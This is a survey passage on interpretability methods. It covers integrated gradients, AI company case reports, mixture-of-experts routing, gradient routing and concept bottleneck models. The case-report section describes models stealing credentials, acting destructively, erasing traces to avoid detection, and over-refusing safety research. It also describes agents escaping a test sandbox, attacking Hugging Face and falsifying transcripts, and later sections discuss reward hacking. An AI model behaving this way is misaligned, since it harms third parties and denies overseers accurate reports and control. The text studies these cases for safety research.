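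### What complete and linear scores can't tell us

Bilodeau and colleagues published an impossibility theorem in 2024 about attribution methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when the outputs of two networks are added together, each component's score is the sum of its scores for the two networks. As Arora and colleagues summarise the theorem, a method with both properties can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output responds to changes near the actual input.

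We can see why by treating A, B and D as the inputs to the rest of the five-component network. The table compares the original rule for the output with two alternatives. All three rules give an output of 0 on the baseline and 4 on the actual input, where A and B are both 2 and D is 1.

| Rule for y | Integrated gradients scores for A, B and D | Rate at which y changes as A rises from 2 |
|---|---|---|
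| 3 × min(1, A + B) + D | 1.5, 1.5, 1 | 0 |
| ¾ × (A + B) + D | 1.5, 1.5, 1 | 0.75 |
| ¾ × (A + B) + D + A × (2 − A) | 1.5, 1.5, 1 | −1.25 |

The extra term in the last row is 0 when A is 0 and when A is 2, so it gets no credit under completeness. But it changes the slope enough that raising A now lowers the output. An investigator who knows only that A scored 1.5 can't tell whether a small increase in A would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. If the last two rules are equally likely, any prediction based on the scores will be right half the time.

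The theorem applies only if the range of possible networks is wide enough to include variants like these. For example, if the investigator knew that the output was a weighted sum of A, B and D, the scores would determine the slopes exactly. The theorem also describes what can happen, so it doesn't show that integrated gradients performs at chance on every real network. It covers only local changes.

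Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem doesn't apply to Matryoshka attribution because its output is a ranking. Raising every score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged, so the scores don't have to satisfy completeness. They put more weight on a second point, that the method directly optimises a task the investigator has chosen, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommended in response to their own result.

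They are right that the theorem doesn't apply, but this only removes one proof of failure and doesn't guarantee that the ranking is correct for a question the method wasn't trained on. As the earlier example of A and B showed, the ranking can put two components that do the same work at opposite ends of the list. A plain gradient is enough for the local question. It gives the correct values in the table (0, 0.75 and −1.25), which it can do because it isn't complete.

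### The cost of a full account

Testing all 2ⁿ combinations of n components would answer all these questions for a given prompt and baseline, and Arora and colleagues argue that a complete account needs every one of those runs. They assume that each component has two settings, actual and baseline, and that the components can interact in any way, so the result for one combination can't be worked out from the others. Testing every combination of the 64 blocks that Nadaf scored in a reward model would take about 18 billion billion runs, or 585 years at a billion runs per second. Even that would not give a full account if activations can also take values between the two settings.

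The number falls quickly if interactions are simpler. If components interact only in pairs, an investigator needs one run with nothing removed, one for each component and one for each pair:

1 + n + n(n − 1)/2

Removing each of 64 components alone and in every pair takes 2,081 runs, including one with nothing removed, which is feasible. In the five-component network, these runs would reveal the redundancy between A and B. They would miss a group of three components that can each do the same job, because the output would not change until all three were removed.

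Nobody can know in advance that a network has only simple interactions, and a result from the benchmark suggests that testing one connection at a time may not be enough. On the names task in Qwen-2.5, patching every connection separately gave a CPR of 1.21, while attribution patching with integrated gradients, which only estimates the effects, scored 1.63. If the effect of a whole circuit were the sum of its connections' effects, the exact measurements should have scored higher.

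## Case reports from AI companies

A company investigating a real failure of its own model can test its explanation by changing the part it suspects and seeing whether the behaviour changes, but it has no planted circuit to compare the explanation with. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published investigations of this kind, only some of which include such a test.

### Good and bad answers to the same prompt

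*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes two investigations at OpenAI. One model had learned through fine-tuning to give inaccurate health information and had begun to misbehave on other subjects, as in the emergent misalignment described earlier. The other sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. Both behaved badly only some of the time, so the researchers could collect a good and a bad completion of the same prompt. They used 35 such pairs for the misaligned model and 148 for the overly agreeable one.

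The researchers looked for the cause among sparse autoencoder features in a middle layer. OpenAI's autoencoders typically have two million features, too many to remove one at a time, so they scored the features with attribution patching, using average activations as the baseline. They then subtracted each feature's score for the good completion from its score for the bad one.

For example, suppose a feature's activation on the prompt is 2 above its average. Each unit of activation adds 0.3 to the log-probability of the bad completion and subtracts 0.1 from that of the good one. The feature's scores are then 0.6 and −0.2, a difference of 0.8. A feature that raises both log-probabilities by the same amount gets a difference of 0.

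The scores cover only the prompt's tokens, where the activations are the same whichever completion follows. The method can therefore find features that made bad completions more likely, but it can't explain why the model gave a bad one on a particular run, since that depended on random sampling. It also misses features that first became active partway through the response.

To test whether features caused the behaviour, Dupre la Tour and Mossing steered the models by adding a feature's direction to the activations or subtracting it, and GPT-5 graded the new responses. They tested the 100 features with the largest attribution differences and, for comparison, the 100 whose activations differed most between the misbehaving model and a separate, well-behaved one. In both investigations, more of the features chosen by attribution could reduce the bad behaviour in the misbehaving model or produce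 it in the well-behaved one. These features also had a larger effect on average.

Minder and colleagues had used activation differences for a different purpose, to identify what a model was fine-tuned on. Fine-tuning can make a feature more active without it causing the behaviour under investigation. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect activation differences to do even worse after broader training, when a model learns many behaviours at once.

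The same feature had the largest attribution difference in both investigations. Amplifying it raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature on either list. The 53% is presumably in percentage points, because the well-behaved model had shown no misalignment before. The feature, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing call "provocative", is most active on heated political argument and promotes words such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable".

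Amplifying this feature made the responses aggressive and inflammatory, often with violent rhetoric. A grader would probably mark such text as misaligned whatever had caused the original bad answers, so the 53% is weak evidence about their cause. The attribution score is more relevant, because a feature can have a high score only if it was active on the original prompts. But the score is an estimate. A direct test would set the feature to its average on those prompts and measure how much less likely the recorded bad completions became. It is also unclear why two such different behaviours share a feature.

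### Wrong numbers, a wrong language and refusals

Developers often publish a system card, a report on a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, includes several investigations of odd outputs. Researchers used sparse autoencoder features, attribution graphs and an activation oracle, which is a copy of the model that Anthropic fine-tuned to take an activation as input and describe what it represents.

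In one test, a tool returned 492 for a calculation whose correct answer was 491, and the model reported that the tool had returned 491. An initial analysis found features related to deception, so Anthropic investigated whether the model had misreported the result on purpose. An attribution graph showed two competing routes to the answer. One ran from the tool's result through a feature for numbers ending in 92. The stronger one ran from a feature for numbers ending in 91, which became active as the model processed the question, before it called the tool. Deception features were active on tokens after the model's answer.

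Anthropic concludes that the model reused its earlier calculation without intending to deceive, and only afterwards represented its report as misleading. The graph is good evidence of where 491 came from but weaker evidence about intent, because a model that deliberately misreported the tool's result would also have to get 491 from somewhere. If the graph is right, suppressing the "ends in 91" feature should make the model report 492.

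A geometry problem provides better evidence, because Anthropic also knew what was in the training data. During training, the model repeatedly derived the correct answer, 24, and then wrote 48, switching between the two many times. Anthropic traced one "48" back to a "say 48" feature that was already active during the problem statement. The oracle described an activation there as recognition of a classic problem whose "standard answer is 48". The training data had in fact listed 48 as the answer, and training had rewarded the model for giving it. This explains why the network would have such a feature, but not why the model kept alternating between the two answers.

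Earlier versions of Opus 4.6 also sometimes replied to English prompts in another language. One user wrote about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian. A feature for Russia became active at the word "next", before "vodka" appeared. The oracle described the message as broken English, probably translated from Russian. Anthropic applied the oracle to five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, its descriptions mentioned that language long before the reply and more often than other languages. The switch therefore seems to have begun with a guess about the user, but Anthropic doesn't identify what in the English text prompted it.

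The model also refused 14% of a set of reasonable requests for help with AI safety research, compared with around 60% for earlier Claude models. One user wanted to make test prompts more realistic, so that a model couldn't tell it was being tested. Opus 4.6 refused, saying this would undermine safety evaluations. That reason made so little sense that Anthropic checked whether it was a cover story. Features for harmful and deceptive requests were active on the prompt, before the response began, which fits the simpler explanation that the model had misclassified the request as harmful. Anthropic found no additional features for concealment or false excuses where the model gave its reasons. This is weak evidence against a cover story, because the autoencoder covers one layer and may not have a feature for every kind of concealment.

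Anthropic reports no steering or ablation test for any of these four explanations. It did use steering to study whether the model behaves better when it represents a situation as a test. Inhibiting one of four directions associated with being tested moderately increased misaligned behaviour in automated audits. Inhibiting the other three, or random controls, had much smaller effects.

### Reckless actions

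Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) relies more on steering. Anthropic studied early versions of the model and believes the final version acts recklessly less often and less severely. It calls activation oracles "activation verbalizers" and warns that their output can include made-up details. Anthropic gives more weight to a concept that appears consistently, especially in descriptions of several tokens.

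In one session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model had no signing credentials. When the user objected that it had done this before, the model searched the file system for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active at several points during the search.

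This feature might have caused the search, or it might have represented a risk that other parts of the network overrode. Anthropic tested this by steering the feature in both directions. Subtracting it made the model pursue the task by ordinary means. Adding it also reduced the search, because the model stopped and refused to continue. In some other cases, moderate amplification made the bad behaviour more common, but stronger amplification led to refusals. Anthropic thinks that such features represent both a forbidden action and its negative connotations, and that the connotations dominate at high strengths. A gradient would miss this reversal because it only measures the effect of very small changes.

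Anthropic also studied destructive actions, such as deleting files without being asked or altering a live database in response to a question. Researchers cut off real transcripts just before such an action and had the model continue each one many times. They then steered it with a large set of features, emotions and personality traits, and counted how often it acted destructively.

Steering with directions for feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering with directions for frustration, paranoia, or traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" had the opposite effect. Transcripts without steering showed a matching pattern, in which the directions for positive emotions were more active before a destructive action than before a harmless alternative, and those for negative emotions and careful traits were less active.

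This is the best-supported explanation in either card, because the same directions predict the behaviour in ordinary runs and change it when researchers intervene. However, it explains how often the behaviour occurs across many transcripts, but not why the model took any particular action. To explain the effect of calm, Anthropic tentatively suggests that negative emotions may make the model stop and think, much as people ruminate when they feel bad.

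Anthropic reports no steering tests for two attempts to hide wrongdoing, so the evidence on them is weaker. In one, the model had instructions not to read database records containing the answer to its task, but an overly broad search returned the answer anyway. The model submitted that answer with a widened confidence interval, reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for avoiding suspicion were active then, but they add little to the reasoning the model had already written. The internal evidence is more useful for the original search, because the absence of active concerning features supports Anthropic's view that the search was an accident.

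In the other case, the model used a configuration file to gain permissions it wasn't supposed to have, and designed the change to erase itself afterwards. A comment in the code gave the innocent reason of keeping later file comparisons clean. But a feature for strategic manipulation was active as the model ran the cleanup, and the verbalizer described a "cleanup to avoid detection". A steering test would be especially useful here because the written explanation and the internal evidence conflict.

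Anthropic had less success explaining how training had changed such behaviour. Cheating and overeager actions were more common in the final model than in the pretrained one, but researchers couldn't attribute the increase to particular features, partly because a feature's effect on behaviour often changed during training. In some cases, a simple text search of the training data worked better. Researchers looked for commands or phrases from the bad behaviour and found examples that had reinforced something very similar.

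### The Hugging Face investigations

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis the same day. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the reports are 37 and 91 pages long.

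METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relied mainly on a copy of an unauthorised message board, where agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files, and on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Neither source contains activations. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it and encrypted its weights. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

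For its own investigation, OpenAI examined records of the evaluation and of earlier training runs, and reviewed the agents' written reasoning and actions in millions of runs. Its report describes no analysis of activations or features, though OpenAI may have done such work without publishing it.

These records still helped explain the agents' behaviour. Of the evaluation's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of these were probably impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to take part. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings for tools they weren't meant to use, and that this behaviour had become more common during one of the runs that contributed to the main model.

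OpenAI also ran a causal test, but it changed the instructions and software around the model instead of the model's internals. In preliminary experiments, using the system prompt and software from OpenAI's products could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The behaviour therefore depended heavily on the setup, but the test did not identify which components of the model responded to the change.

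Transcripts can also be unreliable. Some agents found a way to make the transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the examples it found were small tests, but more careful falsification would have been harder to detect. The transcripts were also so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers.

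Evidence from inside the model could have helped test whether the agents' stated reasons drove their actions. Some agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined in anyway. Steering a feature that represents this boundary might have shown whether it restrained them at all. Investigators could have recovered the activations by running the saved text through the model again, without tools or internet access, but they would have needed the model's weights.

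### What outsiders can check

Readers of these reports see only the cases that a company chose to publish, which may not be typical. In one example from the Mythos Preview card, the model lacked a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a feature for guilt was active as it considered this. Anthropic found the transcript by searching for unusually high activations of features like this one, then discarding groups of results where the reason seemed uninteresting. Readers therefore can't infer from this example how often the feature is active when nothing is wrong. They also don't see the investigations that failed. Lindsey and colleagues reported how often their attribution graphs gave a satisfying explanation, and readers would need a similar figure to judge how often the companies' investigations succeed.

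The developer also has an interest in the conclusion. An innocent explanation for the false report of 491 suits Anthropic better than deliberate deception, although the company also published unflattering evidence about cover-ups. Outside investigators reduce this problem but don't remove it. METR and OpenAI agreed on the investigation's seven questions, but OpenAI chose the dates it covered, could redact non-public information, and allowed at most thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR stands by its conclusions, but it acknowledges that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators. OpenAI's own report gives readers even less to check. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary, objects that the report contains essentially no verbatim model reasoning.

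Anthropic keeps the weights and the autoencoder private, so an outsider who doubts the explanation for 491 can't suppress the "ends in 91" feature and rerun the prompt. But anyone can repeat Arora and colleagues' experiment on the leftover pills, because the weights of Llama 3.1 8B are public. A company could allow similar checks without releasing its weights by letting outside researchers choose interventions and run them on its premises. METR's team worked at OpenAI for six days under a similar arrangement, but with transcripts rather than a model they could alter.

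## Networks that record which module was used

Outsiders could check a company's explanation more easily if the model produced part of the evidence while it ran. A mixture of experts does this to some extent, because software can log which experts the router selects. The experts in a layer take the place of its feed-forward block. At every token, the router multiplies the running vector x by a matrix to get one score per expert, and softmax turns the scores into weights. The layer runs only the few experts with the largest weights and adds up their outputs:

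layer output = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + …

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of a selected expert and gᵢ is its weight. OLMoE, an open model, has 16 layers with 64 experts each. For each token it selects 8 experts per layer, so a complete log holds 128 expert numbers and their weights.

If the log shows that the router didn't select an expert at a token, that expert computed nothing there. It may still have influenced the answer by running at an earlier token, because attention carries information forward. Ruling an expert out therefore requires checking the log for the whole text.

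### What a routing log omits

The router's weight for an expert shows how much the layer scaled that expert's output, but not what the output was. Suppose the router selects two experts at the last token of "The Colosseum is in", with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Without weighting, their outputs would add 0.5 and 4 to the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris". With weighting, they add 0.4 and 0.8, so the expert with the smaller weight contributes more.

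| | Favoured expert | Less-used expert |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the log | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Value of its output before weighting | 0.5 | 4 |
| Direct contribution | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Total from both after setting this expert's output to zero | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Total after removing this expert and raising the other's weight to 1 | 4 | 0.5 |

The less-used expert contributes twice as much as the favoured one, despite its smaller weight. The effect of removing an expert also depends on how it is removed. Together the two experts contribute 1.2. If the software raises the remaining weight to 1, removing the favoured expert increases the total to 4, which makes it look as though that expert opposed "Rome" when it supported it.

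The log also leaves out the attention layers, which process every token and have no router in these models. Attention brings information about the Colosseum to the last token, and a list of experts doesn't show that step. Some models, such as DeepSeek-V2-Lite, also have shared experts that run on every token, so the router never chooses them.

The log also doesn't show why the router chose an expert. An investigator can find out by dividing the expert's score among the earlier components, as in direct logit attribution. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) proposes a network with an explicit routing state that components write to, which makes the causes of a choice easier to audit. But the paper also applied an existing post-hoc method to ordinary mixtures of experts and recovered meaningful rankings of the components behind their choices. A gradient-based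 score predicted the effects of interventions at least about as well. The special design is therefore not necessary for finding out why a router chose an expert.

### Removing the selected expert

Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether experts with larger weights have larger effects in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. At each of 200 token positions in five layers per model, they set the output of the highest-weighted active expert to zero, then did the same for the lowest-weighted one. They compared the increases in prediction error using Cohen's d, the average difference divided by its standard deviation. The largest of the 15 values was 0.231, in OLMoE's last layer, and it is the only one they count as significant.

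Even that result seems to fail their own rule that two statistical tests must agree. Its p-values were 0.0013 and 0.019, and the corrected threshold was 0.01. They had dismissed a similar result for another measure in Qwen because its second p-value was too high. Still, 13 of the 15 differences were positive, which hints at a weak relationship that 200 tokens per layer were too few to establish. Averages over many texts, such as how often the router selects an expert, did not reliably predict an expert's effect either.

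Redundancy explains part of this. When Engmann and colleagues removed seven of OLMoE's eight active experts from one layer at one token, the average prediction error rose by at most 0.083 in the layers they tested from the first to the tenth. In the last layer it rose by 0.431, mostly because the error rose by more than 2.6 at about 5% of tokens. The median increase there was below 0.02. An average over many tokens is therefore a poor guide to the effect at a particular token.

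Results from other removal experiments differ on how selective the damage is. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) removed one expert that the model had selected for a concept, such as religion or time, and compared this with removing a matched expert not associated with the concept. Over 64 prompts per concept, removing the selected expert did not reliably damage the concept more. The model may have compensated for the loss. For time, the relevant words also had a probability of 99.98% before the removal, which left little room for a drop.

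*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) found much larger effects in a different architecture, where the router selects experts by similarity. Blocking one expert lowered the probability of time-related words by 33.7%, and blocking another lowered that of geographical words by 23.2%. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but this is a weak control because the layers appear to have hundreds of experts or more, so a random one would rarely have run on those prompts. Blocking a different expert that had run would better show whether the damage was specific. For two other categories, blocking the expert identified as responsible did almost nothing, because the router rarely selected it on the test prompts.

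Removing several experts at once does show that a model depends on them. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) identified a "standing committee" of experts that the router favours whatever the subject. DeepSeek-V2-Lite normally answered 39% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, and left 3% unanswered. Suppressing the committee in a single layer sharply reduced correct answers and left many more questions unanswered, especially in deeper layers. Engmann and colleagues found small effects in the same model when they removed one expert at one token, whereas this experiment removed several experts throughout each question. It also increased the weights of the remaining experts, which could itself impair the model's answers, as the example with two experts shows.

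### Subjects or surface patterns

A log would be easier to interpret if expert 12 handled biology and expert 40 handled law. According to *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), some researchers believe that experts do specialise in broad subjects, while others believe that they mostly respond to surface features such as syntax. The paper argues that experts perform narrow operations that often occur only within one subject. Its examples include an OLMoE expert for legal citations. Experts tended to handle the forms of words in early layers, syntax in middle layers, knowledge of a subject in deeper layers, and formatting in the last layers.

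*RouterInterp* (2026) argues that each expert covers a collection of small, unrelated domains. This could explain why an earlier study of the model Mixtral found that its router divided text among the experts in much the same way for each broad section of a large text collection. If an expert handles a little of every section, its share of each will look ordinary even though it responds to very specific things. The Mixtral finding is evidence against experts that specialize in those particular sections, but experts might still specialize by a different division of subjects.

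*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) searched the experts for neurons associated with only one domain. Experts typically processed text from several domains, partly because some words occur in every domain. But the router favoured each expert for the domains whose neurons it held in unusually large numbers. A subject label may therefore describe an expert's general tendency correctly but be wrong about what it did at a particular token.

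Developers can encourage clearer groups of experts during training. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) reports that ordinary mixtures of experts perform much worse when restricted to the experts for one domain. The paper's explanation, according to The Decoder's *Researchers train AI model that hits near full performance*, is that ordinary experts tend to respond to things like prepositions and punctuation. EMO's training procedure therefore makes all the tokens in a document share a pool of experts. It averages the routing weights over the document, keeps the d experts with the highest averages and sets the other weights to zero. A small d forces the tokens to use nearly the same experts, and setting d to the total number of experts gives an ordinary mixture.

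Ai2, the research institute that released EMO, says the model keeps nearly all its performance on a given task with only 12.5% of its experts. This is good evidence that the rest aren't necessary for the task. But nobody assigns subjects to the groups of experts in advance, so an investigator still has to work out what each group does.

### One expert for each data source

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) decides in advance what data each expert will learn from. It starts with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on public web text. Each data owner copies the model's feed-forward blocks to create a new expert, places it beside the original and trains it on private data. The attention layers and the original expert stay frozen, which keeps the separately trained experts compatible. The owner also trains one row of the router's matrix, and that row determines when the model uses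 the new expert. A developer can then combine the experts by stacking their rows, without seeing anyone's data. Deleting an expert and its row removes that owner's data source from the model.

The largest version has seven such experts, for sources including news, Reddit posts and academic papers, plus the public one. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news and had little effect on unrelated tasks. Removing an expert can therefore link an output to the training data, which ordinary component attribution does not do. If an answer changes when the news expert is missing, the answer depended on weights that only the news data had trained. The routing log alone is weaker evidence, because the model also uses the public expert often on every kind of text.

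Leakage between modules means that content assigned to one module also ends up in the weights of others. The basic version of FlexOlmo has none, because each owner's data updates only that owner's expert and router row. An optional last step weakens this guarantee slightly. The developer uses a classifier to pick out public documents that resemble each private source, then uses those documents to adjust the whole router. The private data therefore affects the other experts' router rows, but only through the choice of public documents. Deleting an expert also doesn't delete knowledge that other sources contain.

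With four experts, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 on a set of benchmarks (46.7 without the optional step), compared with 36.9 for the public model. An ordinary mixture of experts, trained jointly, scored 46.3 with the same training compute but half the data, and 51.5 with all the data and twice the compute. Training the experts separately therefore did not lower the score at equal compute, but lowered it by 3.7 points at equal data. Running a version with three active experts also took 2.5 times as much compute per answer as running an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model.

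Sharing an expert can expose the data it was trained on. Shi and colleagues gave models the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents and counted how many the models could continue almost word for word in at least one of ten attempts. The rate was 1.6% for the mathematics expert on its own, 0.7% for FlexOlmo with that expert included, and 0.1% for the public model, which had not trained on those documents. The public model apparently succeeded because some openings have only one natural continuation, so reproducing a passage does not prove that a model learned it from a particular source.

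Strict separation becomes harder after the initial training. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) applied a similar method to post-training, the stage that teaches a model skills such as following instructions and using software tools. Keeping all the shared layers frozen no longer worked. For tool use, an expert scored 46.4 when training could change those layers but 20.3 when they were frozen, barely above the untrained model's 19.6. The method therefore lets each owner change shared layers, then averages the results when combining the experts. Deleting an expert afterwards does not remove its owner's influence on that average.

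### Gradient routing

Developers can also assign data to parts of a single network while training it as a whole. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by changing the backward pass. For each training example, the method multiplies the gradient on selected connections by a number α. Setting α to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 0 stops the example from changing earlier weights through those connections. The forward pass stays the same, so the whole network contributes to the prediction but only the chosen part learns from the example.

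In one model, Cloud and colleagues routed the gradients for the word "California" to a single coordinate of the running vector in layers 6 to 18. That coordinate also came to promote "Sacramento", "Oregon" and "Texas", although they had not routed those words. They call this absorption. Once a region handles part of a subject, it also helps predict related text. This reduces the remaining errors on that text, so training pushes the rest of the network less strongly to learn the subject.

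Cloud and colleagues also trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routing 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the prediction error by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so routing virology to them had evidently not kept other knowledge out. They then trained the damaged model briefly on web text to repair it and retrained it on two of the biology texts to see how easily the knowledge returned. The final result was selective, with the error still 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on web text.

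Routing had another drawback in a smaller experiment with children's stories. The more data Cloud and colleagues routed, the worse the model became at the stories it was supposed to stay good at.

Masked training can also create tests with known answers. *LACUNA* (2026) trained language models on invented personal profiles in six groups and let each group update only its own set of weights. Researchers can then check whether a method for removing the profiles changes the weights assigned to them. The known answers cover only where training stored the new information, and a model also uses many weights that training on the profiles never changed when it produces that information in an answer.

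### Measuring leakage

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) develops a stricter version of gradient routing. Examples labelled as the target subject update only a few dedicated heads and neurons. For some of the other examples, the program switches off the dedicated part so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. Unlabelled examples update the whole network, so they are the main source of leakage.

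To measure it, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deleting the dedicated part, they measured the model's error on Spanish and found how much Spanish text an ordinary model needs to reach the same error. The answer was 965,000 tokens, so the leakage was

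965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish text had no label, and it was higher in smaller models. Data filtering, which removes labelled examples before training, has a leakage of 1 by definition because the model learns normally from every example the filter misses.

These figures may be too low. Deleting part of a network can make relevant words extremely improbable even if the remaining weights contain useful knowledge. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other experiments by training a small adjustment to the logits, but not when they measured leakage. An error inflated in this way would make the model seem to have learned from less Spanish than it had.

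They also tried to isolate biology in a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. The method needed about 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same error on general subjects. After they deleted the dedicated part, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to match a normally trained model's error on biology. A model trained without biology or related subjects needed the same amount, while a model whose biology knowledge was suppressed after training needed only 13 million. This is better evidence that most of the knowledge had been in the deleted weights.

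Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small module to every layer for each restricted subject, such as virology. The network has no learned router. During training, the label on the data determines which module runs, and afterwards the operator decides which modules to leave on. A log of the active modules therefore only records the operator's settings. To find out whether an answer used the virology module, an investigator has to switch it off and compare the results. Switching it off raised the error mainly on a small number of specialised words, so this test can show where in a text the module mattered.

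This design deliberately allows some leakage. In the main experiment, half of the batches on restricted subjects also updated the shared weights, which helps the model learn those subjects but makes them less separate from the rest of what it learns. With complete labels, the 800-million-parameter model still performed about as well as models trained on filtered data, on the subjects it was meant to keep and those it was meant to lose. The modules added at most 10% to the active parameters in the feed-forward layers and required no extra training compute.

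Roland and colleagues score the remaining ability as the fraction of an ordinary model's training compute needed to reach the same error. When only half the training data had labels, the model scored 0.60 on subjects whose modules were off, compared with 0.85 for filtering. Some of that 0.60 would remain without any leakage, because general text teaches a model to predict much of the language in a specialist document. In a smaller experiment with complete labels, a model that had never seen one category of story scored 0.65 on it, and the modular model scored 0.61 with that category's module off.

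The results held for models with up to 5 billion parameters, although each of the two largest sizes had only one training run. Nobody yet knows whether the separation persists after post-training.

Wrong or missing labels also limit how well these methods isolate particular texts or behaviours. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) assigns each repeated text its own set of neurons, so that deleting them removes what the model memorised. The method worked much less well when half of the repetitions had the wrong identifier. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies routing to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. It trains two adapters, one to keep and one to delete. Hacks missed by the monitor that is meant to detect them earn a high reward and update both adapters, so the behaviour can survive in the one that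 is kept.

Absorption could reduce this problem if the adapter due for deletion made the undetected hacks likely, since the other adapter would then have less to learn from them. Shilov and colleagues found support for absorption in their language models, where unlabelled Spanish text produced larger relative gradients in the dedicated weights than in the others. In exploratory experiments with reward hacking in toy environments, the two adapters' gradients did not separate as clearly, and the method sometimes failed to remove the hacking.

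## Networks built from readable parts, and what the design costs

A routing log records which expert ran, but someone still has to work out what that expert does. Other designs try to make the parts themselves readable. Some compute the output only from named quantities, such as "bone spurs present". Others leave so few connections between neurons that a person can follow a signal from input to output.

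### Predictions made from named concepts

Koh and colleagues gave the named version its usual form in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Such a model has two halves. One half estimates how likely each concept on a fixed list is to be present in the input, and the other predicts the answer from those estimates alone. For an X-ray of a knee, the second half might calculate

score for severe arthritis = 2 × (bone spurs) + 1.5 × (narrow joint space)

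If the estimates are 0.9 and 0.2, the concepts contribute 1.8 and 0.3. A radiologist who can see that the joint space is narrow can change the 0.2 to 1, which raises the score from 2.1 to 3.3. The trace has two entries, and anyone can predict how an edit will change the score.

Koh and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of ordinary networks on their tasks. But the design needs training data with concept labels, and a list of concepts that covers everything the answer depends on. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the bottleneck often reduces accuracy by discarding useful information that isn't on the list. The trace also begins at the concepts. The half that processes the X-ray is an ordinary network, so nothing shows how it detected bone spurs.

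Editing concepts is also the standard test of such a model. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies it to an image classifier that has to work from a written caption. The researchers took test images from the 20 classes the classifier most often got wrong, added one concept typical of the correct class to each caption, and ran the same classifier again. Accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points, for example from 60.6% to 72.8% on a set of flower photographs. The classifier evidently uses the words in the caption, but the added concept was also a hint about the answer because it came from the correct class. Adding a concept from a wrong class and measuring how much accuracy falls would be a useful control.

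### A concept module inside a language model

No short list of concepts covers everything people write about, and *From Found to Designed* (2026) reports that researchers have only recently begun to build language models around explicit concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was built by the company Guide Labs. The team's software labelled over a trillion tokens of training text with more than 33,000 concepts. The model also learns three times as many unnamed concepts for itself.

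The concept module sits between the last layer and the unembedding. It splits the final vector h into parts:

h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Each concept has an activation between 0 and 1 and a learned vector, and adds the product of the two. The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at each token. Direct logit attribution gives each concept's share of the logit for "Rome", as it does for a neuron.

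This split is exact, as Madsen and colleagues emphasise, but only because they define the remainder as whatever is left of h after subtracting the concepts. The parts would add up to h even if the concepts were random, so exactness is no evidence that the concepts are the right ones. An edit to a concept also works only if the remainder stays fixed, because recalculating the remainder after the edit would restore exactly what the edit had removed.

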